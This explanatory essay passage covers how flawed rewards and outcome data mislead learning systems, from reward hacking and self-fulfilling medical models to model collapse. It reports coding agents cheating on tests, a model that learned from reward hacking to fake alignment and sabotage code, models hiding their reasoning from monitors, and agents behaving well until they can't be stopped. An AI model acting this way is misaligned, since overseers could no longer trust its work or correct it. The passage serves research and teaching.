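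The weak tests inflated the reward by about 8 points. But after 400 steps, the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points is unlikely according to Zhang's analysis. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward also stayed flat. The model was already making the same mistakes before training, so training doesn't seem to have taught it to exploit the tests.

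This is good evidence that imperfect tests don't always ruin training, though only for short runs with small models. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that some studies find training tolerates a checker's errors, while others find it amplifies cheating. One possible reason for the difference comes from its own experiments, where cheating increased when the same trick worked on more problems, but not when each problem had its own copy of the model. Training a shared model may therefore reinforce a habit of storing expected answers, which could work on every problem, more than a bug that happens to pass one problem's tests.

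### Measuring agents that cheat

Coding agents now write more code than developers can read, so developers rely heavily on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

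Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on tasks that needed more than 25,000. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. They did find deliberate cheating, but a programmer who builds two features that don't work together may just have failed at a hard task. The result is equally misleading to someone relying on the visible tests.

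Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and its estimate depended on how it counted those attempts.

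| Attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but the model might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes the model could have done all of them. Leaving those attempts out removes all the evidence from several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

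### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also start to behave badly elsewhere, as MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious users and attempt to sabotage code, none of which the training had rewarded.

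Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable. With the last measure, the model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other misbehaviour. This suggests that the harm came partly from what the model took cheating to mean, and not only from being rewarded for it. Zhang similarly notes that the wrong programs in the small-model experiment looked like honest attempts, so rewarding them may not carry the same risk.

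The researchers taught their model about cheating first, so the study doesn't show how often the problem would arise otherwise. But it does show that a flawed score can cause harm well beyond the task it measures.

### Reading an instrument

Physical measurements need interpretation too. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses robots to mix and heat powders, and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported that the lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

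The lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off a crystal most strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. But an unfamiliar pattern can come from either a new material or a mixture of two others, as the science magazine Helix (2026) explains. Suppose a new compound should produce peaks at 20°, 30° and 40°. A mixture of one known compound with peaks at 20° and 40° and another with a peak at 30° could look much the same. The heights and exact positions of the peaks help to distinguish the new compound from the mixture, but someone has to analyse them carefully.

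In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues used the A-Lab's results as an example of the pitfalls in materials discovery. According to Chemistry World, they concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the work but conceded, in a response quoted in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, that a person could analyse the diffraction data better.

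The dispute ended in January 2026 with a formal correction, *Author Correction*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reanalysed the patterns by hand, and other scientists reviewed the reanalysis. The team removed one compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36 and found the evidence for the other four inconclusive. This lowered the lab's success rate from 71% (41 of 58) to 63% (36 of 57).

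The critics were more successful on the question of novelty. Szymanski and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the system that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The robots heated real powders and made a real material, but the outcome signal was a program's reading of the material's X-ray pattern. If the reading is wrong, a system that learns from it will conclude that a failed recipe worked, and may then try similar recipes. An X-ray pattern also can't show whether a compound is new to science, since that depends on what other people have already made.

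### Can outcomes supply the goal?

Silver and Sutton would correct bad rewards by using the user's satisfaction to adjust which measurements count and how much. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when they see someone exploiting a flaw in the goal. If an agent were making too many paperclips, for example, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They claim only that trial and error can often correct a bad reward.

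Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, objects that this leaves the choice of goal unsolved. His argument is roughly:

1. User feedback selects a reward from combinations of things that a system can measure.
2. A sufficiently capable agent could find a harmful way to raise any of these combinations.
3. So feedback would only be choosing among bad goals, however cleverly it chose.

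For example, a fitness assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could persuade them to take a heart medicine they don't need. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward might stop this, but satisfaction is a measurement too. A model can raise approval without giving good advice, as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did.

Silver and Sutton's answer would be to notice the problem and adjust the reward again. Byrnes accepts that this works for today's systems, but he worries about agents that plan well enough to foresee the adjustment and avoid it, for instance by behaving well until developers can no longer stop them. Another reply is that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway, because customers don't want to buy a coding agent that cheats. But this gives developers a reason to fix the cheating that customers notice, which may not be the most dangerous kind.

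Trial and error seems a reasonable way to correct a goal when its bad effects are visible and reversible. Silver and Sutton give no method for cases where the effects are hidden or irreversible. Premise 2 is also hard to test before such agents exist.

The objection concerns what an agent pursues, and doesn't show that outcomes are a bad way to learn facts. Suppose the fitness assistant predicts that the medicine will lower the user's heart rate by ten beats a minute. A heart monitor can show that this prediction is wrong, but not that a lower heart rate was the wrong goal.

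The user's complaints can correct the assistant's predictions about what the user wants. But an assistant can know what someone wants without trying to provide it, so developers still have to decide what to reward. They could train a model only to predict the consequences of actions, without giving it a goal, but another system could then use those predictions to pursue a bad goal more effectively.

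### What each remedy adds

Hidden tests show whether a solution works on cases the model hasn't seen. They catch stored answers immediately, and with enough tests they catch ordinary bugs too. A program that fails on a fraction *f* of inputs has a (1 − *f*)ᵏ chance of passing *k* randomly chosen tests.

| Inputs on which the program fails | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 105 tests |
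|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 97% | 35% |

Even 105 tests often miss a rare fault, and no number of tests will find the invoice script's bug if none of them uses an empty file. Hidden tests also lose their value if developers keep choosing the model that scores best on them, because the developers are then optimising for those tests.

**Using several measures** helps if they make different mistakes. If three graders each approve 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will approve only 0.1% of bad answers, compared with 10% if they make the same mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as their strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A second language model may therefore add less protection than the calculation for unrelated mistakes suggests.

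Combining different kinds of evidence probably helps more. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models supplemented ordinary software tests by checking that each task and its tests matched and by monitoring how the agent reached its solution. The share of tasks that the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These are the team's own figures, and they can include only the cheating it recognised. The team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep updating their checks.

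Monitoring can also backfire if training penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals, because the model may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing its behaviour. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training on GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning in this way.

**Delayed checks** give bad consequences time to appear. A month of real use might include an empty customer file that no tester thought of. But training can't wait a month for each of several million attempts. It is more practical to follow up a small sample, mostly from the highest-scoring attempts, because training is about to make those more common. Lin and colleagues corrected their predictor this way, using periodic real experiments.

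In a **human audit**, people can check whether the score measured the right thing. Correcting the A-Lab's results required people to reread the patterns and decide what "new" should mean. Audits can also reveal faults in a stricter automatic check. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Under rules that people had settled, only about 48% were definitely wrong, and in some of the other cases the extra tests were at fault.

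People can't read every solution, but random samples are enough to reveal common problems. If 2% of passing solutions are cheats, an auditor who recognises every cheat has an 87% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 100. If only one solution in 10,000 is a cheat, the chance falls to 1%. A hurried auditor may also approve a convincing wrong answer, as people did in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, so auditors need enough time to run the code themselves.

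## What if the prediction changes or hides the outcome?

Real, correctly measured outcomes can still mislead a model if people's decisions influenced what happened or hid some of the outcomes. Better tests and more careful auditors don't solve this problem, because the measurements are already correct.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other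 patients.

The records showed how often patients with asthma die when doctors treat them in the usual way. The hospital needed to know how often they would die if doctors sent them home. Suppose 5% die in intensive care and 30% would die at home. Then

*P*(death | asthma) = 5%, but *P*(death | asthma, do(send home)) = 30%.

As in the prize-or-frog game, more records of the same kind wouldn't help. If no patient with asthma was ever sent home, a million records would still give a predicted risk of 5%. If a hospital then sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, 300 of every 1,000 patients with asthma would die instead of 50.

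A health insurer wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, so 5% is the right figure for its purposes. Caruana (2022) makes this point in lecture slides, where he writes that a model's correctness depends on how people will use it.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers chose a simpler model whose weights they could read and change. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had got wrong. For example, the networks might also have underestimated the risk to pregnant women if those women had received especially good care.

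Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model that was more accurate, using the records of 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma rule again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive treatment. An expert can delete such a rule, but the records don't show what should replace it.

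### Outcomes nobody sees

The hospital knew what happened to all its patients, but a judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to describe data in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Selective labels can keep a mistake going indefinitely. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. In fact, 90% of employees and 90% of self-employed people would repay. But the lender's early records include only ten self-employed borrowers, two of whom defaulted, so its model predicts 80% for this group.

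| Year | Applicants | Predicted to repay | Loans made | Loans repaid | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 employees | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 1 | 1,000 self-employed | 80% | 0 | Unknown | 80% |
| 2 | 1,000 employees | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 2 | 1,000 self-employed | 80% | 0 | Unknown | 80% |

Every new result matches the model's predictions, so a calibration check would find nothing wrong. If the model made the opposite mistake and predicted 90% repayment for a group in which only 80% repay, the lender would make the loans, see the defaults, and correct the prediction.

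Statisticians often correct for missing data by giving extra weight to the kinds of people they rarely observe. If the lender had accepted a random tenth of self-employed applicants, each of those accepted could count ten times. But it accepted none, so there is nobody to weight. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything relevant. They propose instead using cases where experts consistently reach the same decision. This may work well if the experts are reliable, but it replaces the missing outcomes with experts' opinions, so if every loan officer distrusts self-employed applicants, the model will learn to rate them as bad risks.

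Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a model would make better decisions than people. Suppose two defendants have identical records, but one has a supportive family in court and the other has just threatened to flee. The judge releases the first and jails the second. A researcher who sees only the records might assume that both would have returned to court, and conclude that the judge jailed the second defendant unnecessarily.

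In a 2018 study, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by comparing judges. They used data on more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Which judge hears a case there is largely a matter of chance, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and had a model choose the riskiest of them to jail until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. These invented numbers show how the comparison works:

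| Who decides | Released out of 1,000 | Failed to return to court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 90 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 72 |
| Lenient judges, then the model jails 100 more | 800 | 55 |

The model only jails people whom a judge had released, so nobody has to guess any outcomes. In this comparison, it does better than the strict judges while jailing the same number of people.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using the model could reduce crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to about 42% without more crime. These figures come from simulations and depend on assumptions about the people judges had jailed. Comparing judges can test only stricter decisions, because nobody knows what people jailed even by lenient judges would have done if released. Judges may also have good reasons for their decisions besides the outcome the model predicts.

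### Forecasts that change events

Sometimes a prediction affects the event itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. A traffic forecast, for instance, can send drivers onto a different road. If *θ* stands for a model's weights, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of events when people act on its predictions, and *ℓ* for the loss on one event *Z*, the model's performative risk is

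PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

The weights appear twice because adjusting them changes both the predictions and the events. In ordinary training, *D* is the same whatever the model predicts.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges more interest to customers it thinks may default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose 5% would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk. A prediction of *p* then leads to a default rate of 0.05 + 0.5*p*.

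A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease forecast that prompts health officials to act and later looks wrong because they acted. Suppose 10,000 people would fall ill if nobody acted, and officials prevent one case for every two forecast. A forecast of *f* cases then leads to 10,000 − 0.5*f* actual cases.

In this table, each new prediction is the result of the round before.

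| Round | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.8% | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 8.8% | 9.4% | 7,500 | 6,250 |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% | 6,667 | 6,667 |

The predictions in the last row are performatively stable, meaning that each is the best prediction of the events it leads to, so retraining doesn't change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that data resulting from a stable prediction can't refute it.

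But a stable forecast may not lead to a good outcome. When the bank predicts 10%, twice as many customers default as would have at the lowest interest rate. The accurate disease forecast also leads to 1,667 more cases than the forecast of 10,000, which turned out to be double the actual number of cases.

The forecast with the best score can differ from the stable one. The bank's stable prediction of 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09. If the bank predicted 0%, only 5% of customers would default, and its score would be 0.05. The prediction would be wrong, but it would make the customers' behaviour easier to predict. So when a forecast can influence the event, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest forecast gets the best score. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best-scoring predictions are close together under certain conditions, one of which is that small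 changes to the model have only limited effects on events.

Retraining may also never produce stable predictions. Suppose the hospital with the 8% cutoff retrains its model every year on the latest patients. The model first gives patients with asthma a 5% risk, so the hospital sends them home and 30% die. The next year's model gives them a 30% risk, so the hospital admits them and 5% die. The year after that, the model gives them a 5% risk again and the hospital sends them home.

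### Accurate models that harm patients

A model can keep making accurate predictions while it harms people. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It treats only those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though they would have benefited from it because fast-growing tumours respond better.

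Here is the example with invented numbers. As with the forecasts of world events, AUC measures how well the model tells the two outcomes apart (ties count as half).

| | Slow tumours, alive after six months | Fast tumours, alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| The hospital follows the model | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

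At the hospital, 20 more patients die, and the model gets better at predicting who will survive. A calibration check would reveal the change, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast tumours would live and only 20% did. But if the hospital then retrained the model on the new patients, the model would correctly predict 20%, the check would show no problem, and the hospital would go on withholding treatment.

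Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have improved treatment. Either doctors made the same decisions as before, or they changed only treatments that made no difference. A useful model may instead appear to get worse. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them will have one, and the predictions will look too high. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it.

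The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, and the proofs cover only a simple case with two types of patient, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. But in simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC stayed stable or rose even when treatments had ordinary effects. It seems unwise to monitor a medical model only by its accuracy, though they say regulators' guidelines mostly focus on that.

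### Models that learn from models

When a model learns from text that another model wrote, there may be no outcome to learn from. Suppose a model has learned that 75% of drug trials succeed. It writes 1,000 reports of imaginary trials, and a second model learns only from these. By chance, 762 of the reports might describe successes, so the second model learns 76.2%. It then writes the reports for a third model, and so on. No results from real trials are added to correct the drift, so eventually all the reports will describe successes or all will describe failures.

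Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this happens in simple cases like this one. They call the general problem model collapse. Rare things tend to disappear first. If one report in 1,000 mentions a particular side effect, a batch of 1,000 reports has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and then later models can't learn about it.

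The researchers also tested a small language model with 125 million weights. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text (lower is better). Later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher when the researchers kept none of the original articles in the training data, but only slightly higher when they kept a random 10%.

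*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concludes that collapse doesn't happen if developers add each generation's text to the existing data instead of replacing that data. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that collapse generally persists unless the share of model-written data shrinks towards zero. They disagree partly about what counts as collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture of real and model-written data with training on the same amount of real data, and finds that the mixture is worse. *Position* (2025) describes results showing that errors keep growing from one generation to the next when new data replace the old, but not when the data accumulate, even though the share of real data keeps falling. Both findings can be right, since a model can become somewhat worse and then stop getting worse.

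Keeping the old data doesn't always prevent collapse either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can do so in sufficiently well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse badly. Even when it works, it preserves what people wrote, including mistakes such as the 75% success rate for drug trials.

Another approach is to have an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, check the generated data before the next model learns from it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model that generated handwritten digits still produced clear ones after 40 rounds with a verifier. Without one, its digits became badly distorted. But in the paper's mathematical analysis of a simple statistical model, repeated training eventually moves the model towards what the verifier believes. A verifier who wrongly thinks that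 75% of drug trials succeed would therefore stop the models from drifting but leave them with the same wrong figure.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on text it wrote itself, but its verifier can be a program that runs the scripts, so the model learns from what happens when they run.

### When experience teaches people

People can learn the wrong lesson from real outcomes too. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He did it by feeling patients' tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His diagnoses kept coming true because he was spreading the disease, and each success made him more confident.

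Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if feedback is accurate and complete, and "wicked" if it is missing or misleading. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the intuition of experts such as firefighters. Although they came from opposing traditions, in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the expert needs plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

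Weather forecasters get quick feedback, and they find out whether it rained no matter what they predicted. The atmosphere also follows physical laws, and their forecasts don't affect it. A loan officer may wait years for a default and never learns whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so thirty years of experience may teach them less than it seems to.

There is some experimental evidence that quick feedback helps people make predictions. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, asked members of the public to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Under conditions similar to those of an earlier study, people did about as well as algorithms. The algorithms did better on three other datasets, and their lead was particularly large when people weren't told immediately whether they were right. The participants weren't judges, but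 judges rarely get immediate feedback either.

### What an experiment costs

The lender in the earlier example could discover its mistake by lending to 200 randomly chosen self-employed applicants. If 90% of such applicants would repay, there is about a 99% chance that at least 170 of the 200 will repay, which meets the 85% cutoff.

Suppose each default costs the lender $1,000. To break even when 85% of borrowers repay, it must earn about $176 on each repaid loan. If the model was right and only 80% repay, the experiment would lose about $12,000 on average. If 90% repay, lending to all 1,000 self-employed applicants would bring in about $59,000 a year. The experiment is probably worth the risk, though the borrowers who default may suffer as well.

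Random assignment would also answer the hospital's question about asthma, but under the invented figures above, a trial that sent home 500 of 1,000 patients with asthma would cause about 125 extra deaths. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical. Researchers can sometimes use chance differences that already exist, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges, but hospitals may have no useful ones.

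To test whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get it, then comparing how the two groups of patients do. In the radiotherapy example, with 200 cancer patients in each group, 80 would survive with the model and 100 without it. That difference is about twice its standard error, so a trial of that size could easily miss it. The trial would need even more patients if patients of the same doctor tended to have similar results. Comparing the hospital before and after it adopted the model would be cheaper, but other changes at the same time could also affect survival.

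Some forecasts, such as a country's public disease forecast, reach everyone at once, so forecasters can't leave out a group for comparison. They can instead give separate numbers, such as 10,000 cases if nobody acts and 5,000 if schools close. They can then test only one of the two numbers, as with the conditional questions about elections.
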